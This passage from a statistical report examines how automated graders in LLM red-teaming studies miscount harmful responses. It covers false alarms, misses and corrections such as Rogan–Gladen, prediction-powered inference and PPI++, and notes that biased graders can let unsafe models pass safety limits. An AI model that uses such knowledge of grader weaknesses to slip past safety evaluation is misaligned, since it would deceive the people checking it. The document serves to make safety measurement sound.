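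Kumar and colleagues argue instead that the grader misses more harmful responses where there are more of them, so it understates the gap between the two methods. That would follow if the grader missed the same share of harmful responses under both methods. But then the share of unflagged responses that are harmful would differ between the methods, and the pooled labels don't show which of these two shares is closer to being equal.

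The estimate of 21.6% also assumes that error rates are the same across models. They may well differ, because about a third of the labelled responses came from models with no safety training, which gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of requests. If most of the 13 misses came from those models, the rates reported for the trained models could be nearly right. A breakdown of the misses by model and training method would help settle this.

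*AI Security Leaderboard* also labeled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which account for 400 of its 600 labels. If the grader flagged fewer than half of those two models' responses overall, the 23.6% miss rate given earlier is probably too low.

### When the direction of error is uncertain

All 43 false alarms in *SARSteer* are responses that open with a clear refusal and then add related but harmless material, such as why the request is dangerous or how to prevent the harm. The grader apparently flagged them because of their topic, so an overcount of successful attacks is plausible wherever models often answer this way.

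However, as with the MLCommons benchmark, the sample's false alarm rate (here 13.7%) can't apply throughout the study, because some reported ASRs are lower than that. With the paper's defence, Qwen2-Audio's ASR is 10.8% on the main benchmark and 0.58% on another. The labelled sample probably contained an unusually large share of flagged responses. The grader flagged 45% of the sample, but only about 24% of responses on the main benchmark, averaged over the same five models with and without the defence.

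If so, the errors are easier to interpret when grouped by the grader's verdict. 43 of the 226 flagged responses were harmless, and 3 of the 274 unflagged ones were harmful. At a flagged rate of 10.8%, those shares imply a true ASR of about 9.7%, so the reported figure is slightly too high. At flagged rates below about 5%, misses would outnumber false alarms and the reported figure would be too low. That threshold is rough because it depends on just three misses. The grader flagged none of Kimi-Audio's responses on one benchmark, so it made no false alarms that could offset a miss, and the reported 0% can only be a lower bound, not the supposed upper bound.

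A one-sided result in a small sample may also be partly luck. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports no misses, but its kappa implies that only 40 to 52 of the 97 responses were harmful. Finding no misses among that many rules out only miss rates above roughly 6% or 7%. The direction of the errors also depended on the grader. Llama Guard 3, which the paper relied on, overcounted successful attacks, while another classifier, ShieldGemma, missed 10 responses that people judged compliant.

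Errors can also be concentrated in one condition of an experiment. In the same paper, the grader's success rate was 32.3% for a control condition in which the researchers altered one model's activations in a random direction. People found far fewer successes in that condition, but their rates were close to the grader's in the main condition. The correction strengthened the paper's conclusion, because the control should have had little effect. If the grader had overcounted successes in the main condition instead, the correction would have weakened the conclusion.

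### False differences between models

Many safety tests compare models or defences, and researchers may hope that the grader's errors cancel. They cancel if two models have the same true ASR and the grader has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate on both. If the grader's error rates differ between the models, their measured ASRs can differ even though their true ASRs are the same.

Suppose two models each have a true ASR of 10%, and the grader's sensitivity is 90% on both. Its false alarm rate is 10% for the first model and 6% for the second, perhaps because the second model's refusals are shorter. The flagged rates are then 18% and 14.4%. Overall agreement is about 92% and kappa is 0.64. With 1,000 responses from each model, a standard test at the 5% significance level would show a significant difference between the models in about 59% of repeated studies. With 10,000 from each, it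 would almost always show one.

Higher agreement can make this worse. Suppose instead that the grader never misses a harmful response and has a false alarm rate of 0% on the first model and 4% on the second. The flagged rates are 10% and 13.6%, the same distance apart as before. Kappa rises to 0.91, but the test now finds a false difference in about 70% of studies with 1,000 responses per model. The errors common to both models had added random variation that partly hid the bias, so removing them made it easier to detect.

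Arawjo ran a large set of simulations in which the conditions did not truly differ, and applied standard tests to the raw scores of graders with varying amounts of bias and noise. A sound test would report a false difference 5% of the time. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false difference was highest, by most measures, when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". The risk returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99.

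For yes-or-no verdicts, which attack success rates are based on, a higher kappa did reduce the risk. But at a kappa of 0.81, the same as in *SARSteer*, tests still found false differences about 37% of the time. That figure depends on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate, so it is not a forecast for any particular safety test. With unbiased graders, the rate stayed at 5% whatever their agreement, which suggests that bias causes the false findings and disagreement alone does not.

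Arawjo also gives an example using real data from 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six language models and compared them with the human scores on 30 essays per topic. Agreement was 0.66 by weighted kappa, yet a test on the raw model scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). The models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06.

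Labeling different essays would not have prevented the mistake, because a test on raw scores does not use the labels. Over 300 random draws of essays to label, the median kappa was 0.63 and the false finding appeared every time. When Arawjo used the labels to correct the scores, by a method called prediction-powered inference, the overall test found a difference in 5% of the draws.

Bias can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo constructed a case in which a change to a system made its answers shorter and 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but the grader favoured longer answers. The grader's raw scores changed by −0.08 points. Its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human scores on the labelled answers, so it would have passed an ordinary validation. A safety test could fail in the same way if a defence shortens refusals or adds explanations to them, since either change could alter the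 grader's false alarm rate along with the model's behaviour.

Arawjo therefore recommends correcting the scores no matter how high the agreement is. Agreement is still worth measuring because it helps predict how much human labelling a grader can save once its scores are corrected.

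## Correcting the count with the grader's estimated error rates

A tester who knows how often a grader misses harmful responses, and how often it raises false alarms, can work back from the flagged rate to the true ASR. The flagged rate is (1 − specificity) + J × ASR. Subtracting the false alarm rate and dividing by J gives

ASR = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / J

In the invented test this is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 10%, which is the true rate.

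Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from screening test results. According to *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), Rogan and Gladen argued that a procedure only counts as a test if it detects disease better than chance, which here means that J must be above zero. When J is zero, the flagged rate is the same whatever the true ASR, so the ASR can't be recovered from it. A J just above zero, like that of the phrase list from the GCG study, is nearly as bad, because dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator.

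The error rates reconstructed from Said and Sani's labels give a J of 0.735. If those rates hold throughout their study, the correction raises the overall ASR from the flagged rate of 64.8% to 70.5% and lowers the ASR for future-tense requests from the flagged rate of 42.8% to 40.5%.

### How precise the corrected rate is

The corrected ASR depends on three estimates, each with sampling error. The delta method combines these errors, and its first step is to calculate how much the corrected ASR changes when each estimate changes slightly. Raising the flagged rate by one point raises the corrected ASR by 1/J points. Raising the estimated specificity by one point raises it by (1 − ASR)/J points, which is less because specificity also increases J, the denominator. Sensitivity appears only in the denominator, and raising it by one point lowers the corrected ASR by ASR/J points.

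Squaring each of these slopes, multiplying by the variance of the corresponding estimate and adding the results gives

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − ASR)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + ASR² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

F is the fraction of the n graded responses that the grader flagged. Sp is the grader's specificity, estimated from m₀ responses labelled harmless, and Se is its sensitivity, estimated from m₁ responses labelled harmful. In the invented test, n is 10,000, and a random sample of 400 labels gives m₀ = 360 and m₁ = 40 on average.

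| Estimate | Its standard error (points) | Effect on ASR per point | Resulting error in ASR (points) | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged rate, 18% | 0.38 | 1.25 | 0.48 | 6% |
| Specificity, 90% | 1.58 | 1.125 | 1.78 | 84% |
| Sensitivity, 90% | 4.74 | −0.125 | 0.59 | 9% |

The combined standard error is 1.94 points, so the 95% interval is 10% ± 3.8 points. Sensitivity is by far the least precise of the three estimates, but its error adds little uncertainty here because it only affects the 10% of responses that are harmful. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate. Even with an unlimited number of graded responses, the interval would only narrow to ± 3.7 points.

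(The formula treats the labelled sample as separate from the graded set. If the 400 responses come from the 10,000, the overlap changes the result only slightly.)

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which the specificity estimate matters even more. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier validation study had found that the test correctly identified 208 of 221 infected people and 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four-fifths of the estimate's variance comes from specificity, which was measured on only 32 people, with one false positive. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% with no false positives and −1.0% with two.

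*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's interval, the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. If the labelled sample contains no grader errors, the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the grader's error rates, just as the textbook interval for a single proportion shrinks to zero width when the count is zero.

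Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014. It adds a few imaginary observations to each count:

- 1.92 flagged and 1.92 unflagged responses to the graded set
- one correct pass and one false alarm to the harmless labelled responses
- one correct flag and one miss to the harmful ones.

The tester then recomputes the corrected ASR and its standard error from the adjusted counts, and moves the centre of the interval by

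2 × 1.96² × [ASR × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − ASR) × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀]

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of that centre, and any part below 0% or above 100% is cut off. In the example, the adjusted sensitivity is 37/42 and the adjusted specificity is 325/362. The adjustments move the centre by only 0.02 points and widen the interval from 6.2% to 13.8% without them to 6.1% to 14.0% with them. Their effect is larger when the labelled sample is small or the grader makes very few errors on it.

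### Corrected rates below zero

The numerator of the correction is the flagged rate minus the false alarm rate, so the corrected ASR is negative whenever the grader flags a smaller share of the graded set than of the harmless labelled responses. This can happen by chance. Suppose the invented grader scores a model with a true ASR of 1%. It flags about 10.8% of responses, and a random sample of 400 labels contains about 396 harmless ones. The grader is expected to raise about 40 false alarms on those, but 43 or more would make the corrected ASR negative, which happens about 30% of the time.

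Lee and colleagues' software replaces negative results with zero. This is sensible for a single report, since an ASR can't be negative, but it makes the corrected rates too high on average over many tests of safe models. A zero should also be reported with its interval, because in this example a corrected rate just below zero would still have an upper limit of nearly 4%.

A corrected ASR far below zero means something else is wrong. The MLCommons ensemble's measured error rates, which can't hold across its benchmark, give a corrected ASR of −42%. Edwards and colleagues explain that such results can arise when error rates from the validation data don't apply to the main study. Replacing −42% with zero would hide the problem.

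### When correction increases the error

Correction removes bias but adds variance, so it can make an estimate worse. Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues warn that with small datasets, correcting a classifier's count may leave it further from the truth. Veterinary researchers face the same choice when they estimate disease prevalence, and Greiner's *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator* proposes a rule for when to apply the correction.

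One way to decide whether to correct the rate is to compare root-mean-square errors, which combine bias and variance into a typical distance from the truth. In the invented test, with 400 random labels and a true ASR of 10%, the uncorrected rate is typically off by 8.0 points and the corrected rate by 1.9. If the true ASR is 45%, the grader flags 46%, so there is little bias to remove. The uncorrected rate is then typically off by 1.1 points and the corrected rate by 2.0. For this grader and 400 labels, correction increases the typical error whenever the true ASR is between about 40% and 60%.

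That isn't a strong argument against correcting, because a tester can't know that the bias is small without estimating the error rates. Most safety tests have true rates well below 40%, where this grader's uncorrected rate would be much less accurate.

The corrected rate is slightly biased because it is a ratio of estimates. Lee and colleagues consider the case where sensitivity and specificity both equal q and the labels are split evenly between harmful and harmless responses. They show that the corrected rate is then less biased than the uncorrected one once the number of labels is well above 2q/(2q − 1)², which is about 3 for q = 0.9 and 30 for q = 0.6. The approximation is crude for such small samples, but it suggests that the main drawback of correcting is the added variance.

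### Does the interval contain the true rate?

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data from a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Each simulated study had 1,000 graded responses and 200 labelled ones, 100 from each true class. They ran 10,000 studies at each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values near 75%, where this grader's false positives and false negatives cancel out. The corrected interval contained the true rate in close to 95% of studies at every rate tested. The results were similar for three other combinations of sensitivity and specificity, and with 500 labels instead of 200.

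An interval with good coverage can still be wide. At a true rate of 10%, this grader would flag 36% of responses, and the variance formula gives a corrected interval of about ± 14 points. This width accurately reflects the tester's uncertainty, but a result of "between 0% and 24%" would be of little use in a safety report. If the tester had instead taken 200 responses at random and counted the harmful ones by hand, the interval would have been about ± 4 points.

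Lee and colleagues then tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They wanted to estimate each model's win rate against randomly chosen opponents. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers. The researchers randomly set aside 10% of the pairs to estimate the grader's error rates, corrected the win rate on the other 90%, and repeated this 100 times.

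| Model | Coverage of the 95% interval | Average width (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-13B | 96% | 19.3 |
| Claude-v1 | 95% | 26.2 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 97% | 25.6 |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 99% | 26.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 17.8 |

Correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate at least as often as they should. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish models whose win rates differ by a few points. The experiment provides little evidence about very low rates, which are common in safety tests, because win rates against random opponents centre on 50%.

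### When human labels alone do better

In the invented test, a tester could ignore the grader and use only the 400 random labels, of which 40 on average are "harmful". The textbook interval would be 10% ± 2.9 points. The corrected rate has a wider interval, ± 3.8 points, even though it uses the same labels plus 10,000 grader verdicts. About 240 human labels alone would give an interval of that width.

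Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction does better than this. Suppose that sensitivity and specificity both equal q, the labels are a random sample of m responses, and the graded set is so large that its sampling error vanishes. On average, m₀ is (1 − ASR) × m and m₁ is ASR × m. The specificity and sensitivity terms of the variance then add up to q(1 − q)/m, whatever the ASR, and dividing by J² gives the variance of the corrected rate. The variance of the human count is ASR × (1 − ASR)/m. The correction is therefore at least as precise when

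ASR × (1 − ASR) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

When q is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.09/0.64, or 0.141. ASR × (1 − ASR) reaches that value at an ASR of 16.9%, so the correction is less precise than human labels alone for any ASR below about 17% or above about 83%. At an ASR of 10%, both rates would have to be at least 92.9% for the grader to help, and at an ASR of 1%, at least 99.0%. If both rates are below 85.4%, the correction is never more precise than human labels alone.

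The same reasoning works for graders whose sensitivity and specificity differ. Assuming their measured error rates apply, the graders compared earlier have the following ranges.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | True ASRs at which correction beats human labels alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 0.900 | 0.900 | 17% to 83% |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 0.764 | 0.977 | 6% to 65% |
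| Maple and colleagues | 0.836 | 0.621 | None |

The leaderboard's grader misses nearly a quarter of harmful responses, but it is useful at lower ASRs than the invented grader because it raises so few false alarms. At low ASRs, most responses are harmless, so specificity matters more than sensitivity.

Said and Sani's 270 labels show the same problem in a real study. The grader flagged 65.6% of them and 64.8% of the full set, as expected if the labelled sample was random. If it was, the human labels alone give an ASR of 71.5% ± 5.4 points. Correcting the grader's verdicts on all 1,440 responses gives 70.5% ± 6.5 points.

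Adding data makes the estimate less precise because the correction uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. It discards the share of labelled responses that people found harmful, which prediction-powered inference keeps. That share is informative only if the labelled responses are a random sample of the graded set. When they aren't, the correction has an advantage, because it requires only that the error rates measured on the labelled responses also hold for the graded set. Testers can also make the correction more precise by choosing how many harmful and harmless responses to label.

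### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a model's ASR is below an agreed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. The null hypothesis is that the true failure rate is at or above the limit. The model passes only if that hypothesis is rejected, and the test is designed to pass an unsafe model at most 5% of the time.

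Instead of correcting the flagged rate, they convert the limit L into the flagged rate that a model exactly at the limit would produce:

F* = (1 − specificity) + J × L

They then subtract a margin for sampling error. The model passes if its flagged rate is below

F* − 1.645 × √(F*(1 − F*)/n + (1 − L)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + L² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁)

The terms under the root are those of the Rogan–Gladen variance, calculated at the limit. They are not divided by J² because the comparison is between flagged rates. In the invented test with a limit of 15%, F* is 22% and the margin is 2.6 points, so the model passes if the grader flags less than 19.4%. The grader flagged 18%, so the model passes. The strictest limit the model could pass is about 13%.

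Feng and colleagues also compare this test with an ideal version in which the tester knows the grader's error rates exactly. The difference can be large. Suppose the true ASR is 10% and the limit is 15%, so the model should pass. With known error rates, the test using the invented grader and 10,000 graded responses would pass it almost every time. If the error rates were instead estimated from human labels on 400 random responses, the test would pass it about 82% of the time, less often than a test using those human labels alone (about 92%). With a better grader, the test with estimated error rates would outperform the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, it would pass the model about 99% of the time.

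Their condition for the grader to help corresponds to Lee and colleagues' condition, and the two are identical when the limit equals the true rate. They also suggest using prior knowledge to narrow the gap, for example by assuming that sensitivity is at least 80%. This makes safe models more likely to pass, but if the assumption is wrong, it also makes unsafe models more likely to pass.

The researchers tried the test on SafeRLHF, a dataset of Alpaca-7B responses that people had marked as safe or unsafe. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters served as graders. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers drew new labelled and graded samples, and they varied the limit from 1% to 99%. When the grader was reliable, the test passed safe models considerably more often than human labels alone did. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still, but no method beat the ideal version of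 the test with known error rates.

A small labelled sample can make the test give the wrong result. Feng and colleagues describe a hate-speech classifier whose true error rate was 41%, above the limit of 30%. In one sample of 25 labels, the grader caught all 8 of the classifier's errors but raised false alarms on 9 of the 17 correct verdicts, an estimated false alarm rate of 52.9%. These estimates put F* at 67.0%. The grader flagged only 44.7% of the large set, so the classifier passed. The Rogan–Gladen correction would have revealed the problem, because it gives an impossible error rate of −17%. A tester should therefore calculate the corrected rate before accepting a pass, and distrust the labelled sample if the result is far below zero.

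### Is the guarantee valid for small samples?

Feng and colleagues prove that their test's chance of a false pass is at most 5% plus an error term, which arises because the proof approximates binomial counts with a normal distribution. This is weaker than the "finite-sample" control they claim, which would mean that the 5% limit holds for the number of labels a tester has. They don't state the size of the error term, only that it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, 1/√m₀ and 1/√m₁. With 40 harmful labels, 1/√m₁ is 0.16, so the error term could be larger than the 5% limit itself.

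The test can pass a model whose true ASR is at the limit more often than the intended 5% of the time. Suppose the limit is 10%, the model's true ASR is exactly 10%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and never raises false alarms. The grader flags about 9% of 10,000 responses. If the labelled sample contains 20 harmful responses, there is a 12% chance that the grader flags them all. The estimated sensitivity is then 100% with no apparent uncertainty, and the model passes if its flagged rate is below 9.5%, which it nearly always is. Including the other ways it can pass, the model passes about 13% of the time. With 40 harmful responses in the labelled sample, it passes about 9% of the time.

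The paper says the approximation may lose precision with fewer than five labels or when failures are rare, but this example has 20 harmful labels and a failure rate of 10%. Adding imaginary observations, as Lang and Reiczigel do, would help because it keeps the estimated variance above zero, though their interval is also approximate.

Feng and colleagues suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future improvement. A tester could calculate these separately for the flagged rate, sensitivity and false alarm rate, allow each a third of the 5% risk, and pass the model only if it would pass with all three at their least favourable bounds. If the labels are independent, this guarantees that the total risk stays within 5% at any sample size, but the strictest limit the model could pass in the invented test would rise from about 13% to about 17%. With an exact bound on the human labels alone, with 40 harmful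 responses in 400, the model could pass a limit of about 13%.

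## Correcting the count with a random sample of human labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity, then calculates the ASR from them. If the labelled sample is drawn at random from the graded set, a tester can skip estimating those rates and measure the error in the count directly. In the invented test, 400 random labels contain on average 36 false alarms and 4 misses, so the grader's count for the sample is 32 too high, which is 8 percentage points. A random sample should resemble the whole test, so the tester subtracts 8 points from the flagged rate of 18% and gets a corrected ASR of 10%.

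This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for scientists in fields such as astronomy and ecology who have many machine-learning predictions but few measurements. Arawjo used it to correct the essay scores described earlier.

### The estimate and its variance

Let F be the flagged rate in the graded set, f the flagged rate in the labelled sample, and H the share of the labelled sample that people marked as harmful. The grader's average error in the sample is f − H, so

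PPI estimate = F − (f − H)

This estimate is unbiased. Over repeated random samples, f and F both average out to the grader's flagged rate on all such responses, so they cancel, and H averages out to the true ASR. The proof doesn't depend on the grader's sensitivity or specificity, so it holds for a grader that fails on one topic and not on others, and even for one that flags at random.

The variance has two parts. The flagged rate in the graded set contributes F(1 − F)/n, where n is the number of graded responses. In the labelled sample, each false alarm counts as +1, each miss as −1 and each agreement as 0. The average square of these numbers is D, the share of responses on which the grader and the person disagree, and their average is f − H. With m labels,

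variance = F(1 − F)/n + [D − (f − H)²]/m

In the invented test, D is 10% and f − H is 8%, so the bracket is 0.10 − 0.0064 = 0.0936. The standard error is 1.58 points and the 95% interval is 10% ± 3.1 points. (Like the Rogan–Gladen interval of ± 3.8 points, this treats the labelled sample as separate from the 10,000 graded responses.)

The correction depends on choosing the responses to label at random. If labellers skip responses that are hard to judge, the grader's errors in the sample no longer represent its errors in the full test. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that when the chance of a response being labelled depends on the unseen label a human would give it, every method goes wrong, including a plain count of the human labels.

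The tester also has to finalize the grader before using the labels. Song and colleagues warn against "double-dipping", or training a predictor on the same data that later corrects it. A safety tester could easily do this by rewriting the grading prompt until the grader matches the 400 labels. The grader would then make fewer errors on those responses than on the rest, so the correction would be too small and the interval too narrow.

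### Why plain PPI can lose to human labels alone

The 400 labels alone give an interval of 10% ± 2.9 points. Adding the grader's 10,000 verdicts with plain PPI widens it to ± 3.1 points.

Plain PPI can overcorrect for an unlucky sample. Suppose the 400 responses include 80 flagged ones instead of the expected 72. Half of the flagged responses are harmful, as usual, which makes 40, and 4 of the 320 unflagged ones are harmful too. The ASR estimated from the human labels is then 44 in 400, or 11%, which is one point too high. The tester can see that the sample is unusual, because the grader flagged 20% of it but only 18% of the full set. Plain PPI subtracts this two-point difference from 11%, which gives 9%. It should subtract only one point, because half of all flags are false alarms, so the two extra points of flagged responses added only one point of harmful ones.

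According to Song and colleagues, when the labelled sample is a small part of the data, plain PPI is more precise than human labels alone only if the variance of the grader's verdicts is less than twice their covariance with the human labels. In the invented test, the variance is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476. The covariance is the share of responses that are both flagged and harmful (0.09) minus the share expected by chance (0.18 × 0.10 = 0.018), which is 0.072. Twice that is 0.144, slightly less than the variance, so plain PPI is slightly less precise than human labels alone.

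For yes-or-no verdicts, the condition means that plain PPI helps only if the grader's precision is more than 50 points higher than the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. Here the two figures are 50% and 1.2%, so the gap is slightly too small. Precision falls as harmful responses become rarer, so plain PPI does worst on the safest models. With a true ASR of 1% and the same grader, plain PPI's interval is about ± 3.0 points, compared with ± 1.0 for the human labels alone.

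### PPI++ and the best weight

The obvious remedy is to correct by less. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, put a weight λ on the grader's contribution and let the data choose it. For an ASR, their estimate is

PPI++ estimate = H + λ(F − f)

A weight of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because F − f averages zero under random selection. The weight does affect the variance, which is

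H(1 − H)/m + λ² × F(1 − F) × (1/n + 1/m) − 2λ × C/m

where C is the covariance between verdicts and human labels. The middle term is the noise that the verdicts add, and the last is the noise they remove. As a function of λ this is a parabola, and setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

best λ = n/(n + m) × C / [F(1 − F)]

In the invented test, the weight is 0.96 × 0.072/0.1476, or 0.47. In the unlucky sample, PPI++ subtracts 0.47 × 2 points from 11% and gets 10.1%.

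Putting the best weight back into the variance gives

H(1 − H)/m × [1 − ρ² × n/(n + m)]

The factor outside the bracket is the variance of the human labels alone. Inside the bracket, ρ² is the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels, C² / [F(1 − F) × H(1 − H)]. Here ρ² is 0.39, so PPI++ removes about 38% of the variance and narrows the interval from ± 2.9 points to ± 2.3. A tester using only human labels would need about 640 of them to get an interval that narrow.

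A useless grader has a correlation of zero, so its best weight λ is zero and PPI++ uses only the human labels. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic therefore claim that their intervals always improve on those from labels alone, but this guarantee is for large samples. The tester has to estimate λ from the same labels, which adds noise and can cancel the benefit of a weak grader when there are only a few dozen labels.

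### Counting flagged and unflagged responses separately

The same estimate can be reached without any weight. Half of the labelled responses that the grader flagged are harmful (36 of 72), and so are 1.2% of those that it didn't flag (4 of 328). The graded set shows how large each group is, so

ASR = 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 1.2% = 10%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matches PPI++. The weight in PPI++ acts as the slope of a straight line that predicts the human label from the verdict. A yes-or-no verdict takes only two values, and a straight line can always pass through two points, so the best line passes through the harmful share of each group. Its slope is the difference between the two shares, 50% − 1.2% = 48.8 points. Multiplying this slope by n/(n + m) gives the best λ of 0.47. Plain PPI in effect uses a slope of 1,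 as if every flagged response were harmful and every unflagged one harmless.

This also explains why the correlation is squared. A count of human labels varies from sample to sample because the sample may contain too many or too few flagged responses, and because the flagged and unflagged groups may each contain too many or too few harmful ones. In the invented test, the first source accounts for 39% of the variance, which is ρ². The correction removes almost all of that part, because the share of flagged responses is known from the graded set. The remaining 61% comes from variation within the groups, and only more human labels or a better grader can reduce it.

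Statisticians worked this out long before language models existed. Jerzy Neyman published a theory of double sampling in 1938, which *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations* describes as his last contribution to survey sampling. In double sampling, also called two-phase sampling, a survey takes a cheap measurement on a large sample and an expensive one on a smaller sample drawn from it. In 1970 Tenenbein applied the idea to a cheap classifier that makes mistakes and an expensive one that doesn't.

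Swensen (1988), in *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements*, used Tenenbein's method for Norwegian employment statistics. The cheap classifier was a set of government registers, which were sometimes out of date, and the accurate one was a quarterly interview survey. The estimate multiplies the share of people in each register category by the share of interviewed people in that category who were really in the labour force. That is the flagged-and-unflagged calculation above. Swensen reports that Tenenbein had proved it to be the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable, with a variance of

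ASR × (1 − ASR) × [(1 − ρ²)/m + ρ²/N]

in this report's terms, where N is the total number of responses, labelled or not. This is algebraically the same as the PPI++ variance. Swensen also worked through some invented populations. With a squared correlation of 0.40, close to the grader's 0.39 here, using the registers cut the variance of an estimated change between two separate surveys to 60% of what interviews alone would give. With a squared correlation of 0.77, it fell to 23%.

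For an ordinary ASR, then, PPI++ has no advantage over Tenenbein's method in large samples. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues acknowledge that plain PPI draws on earlier work; survey statisticians know it as the difference estimator. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, adds that PPI's central guarantee, validity however bad the predictions, is the defining property of a whole family of survey methods. PPI and PPI++ do go beyond the earlier work by covering medians and regression coefficients as well as averages, and by accepting predictions from any model without assumptions about how the model works.

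### When some responses are more likely to be labelled

Plain PPI assumes that every response was equally likely to get a human label. In the validation described earlier, Kumar and colleagues instead labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses and found 1 false alarm and 13 misses. Suppose again that their grader flags 10% of all responses. Plain PPI would add (13 − 1)/200, or 6 points, and give an estimate of 16%, compared with 21.6% from the group-by-group calculation.

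The difference arises because unflagged responses, where most of the errors are, make up half of the sample but 90% of the test. To correct for this, weight each label by the number of test responses it represents. If the test has 10,000 responses, each labelled flagged response represents 10 and each labelled unflagged response represents 90. The weighted error is (1 × 10 − 13 × 90)/10,000, or −11.6 points, and subtracting it from 10% gives 21.6% again.

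The general theory comes from research on missing data. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994), in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, proposed a class of weighted estimators for data missing "by design or happenstance". Kang and Schafer (2007) describe later doubly robust methods as a refinement of this approach. A doubly robust estimator combines a model of which values are missing with a model that predicts the missing values. In large samples, it gives the right answer if either model is correct.

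Medical researchers often have to guess why patients' data are missing, so they need an estimate that is valid if either their model of the missing data or their model of the outcomes is right. A safety tester who selects responses at random knows each one's exact chance of being labelled. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses this in a design where a language model rates everything and experts rate a selected part. Because the labelling probabilities are known, the estimate is valid even if the language model predicts the experts' ratings badly.

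Song and colleagues caution that plain PPI is not doubly robust in the usual sense, because it assumes that every response had the same chance of being chosen for labeling. If the chances were unequal, the tester has to include them in the calculation, and so has to record them when drawing the sample. Unequal sampling can also make the estimate more precise if the tester labels a larger share of the responses on which the grader is least reliable.

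### How the corrections compare

The Rogan–Gladen correction turns out to have the same form as PPI++. Its estimated sensitivity and specificity come from the labelled sample, so they reproduce that sample's flagged rate exactly: f = (1 − specificity) + J × H. Substituting this into the correction gives

Rogan–Gladen estimate = H + (F − f)/J

This is the PPI++ formula with a weight of 1/J. J is at most 1, so the weight is at least 1, and in the invented test it is 1.25. Plain PPI uses a weight of 1, while PPI++ uses the best weight, which is always below 1. The variance is a parabola with its lowest point at the best weight, so Rogan–Gladen can't do better than plain PPI, and plain PPI can't do better than PPI++.

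| Method | Weight on the grader | Estimate from the unlucky sample | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 11.0% | ± 2.9 points |
| PPI++ | 0.47 | 10.1% | ± 2.3 points |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 9.0% | ± 3.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.25 | 8.5% | ± 3.8 points |

Chen and colleagues reach the same ordering by comparing the variance formulas. They also use semiparametric efficiency theory to derive the lowest large-sample variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve when the labels are a random sample and the only other information is the grader's yes-or-no verdict. Maximum likelihood and PPI++ with its best weight both reach that limit. Plain PPI and Rogan–Gladen have higher variance unless the grader is perfect.

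The choice matters more for some graders than for others. The next table shows the formulas' results for the graders compared earlier, assuming a true ASR of 10%, 400 random labels, 10,000 graded responses and each grader's measured error rates.

| Grader | Squared correlation | Human labels alone | PPI++ | Plain PPI | Rogan–Gladen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 0.39 | ± 2.9 | ± 2.3 | ± 3.1 | ± 3.8 |
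| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 0.56 | ± 2.9 | ± 2.0 | ± 2.1 | ± 2.7 |
| Maple and colleagues | 0.08 | ± 2.9 | ± 2.8 | ± 5.0 | ± 10.4 |

With the leaderboard's grader, which raises few false alarms, every correction gives a better estimate than the human labels alone, and plain PPI is nearly as good as PPI++. With the MLCommons ensemble, PPI++ is the only correction that isn't worse than using the human labels alone, and it is only slightly better.

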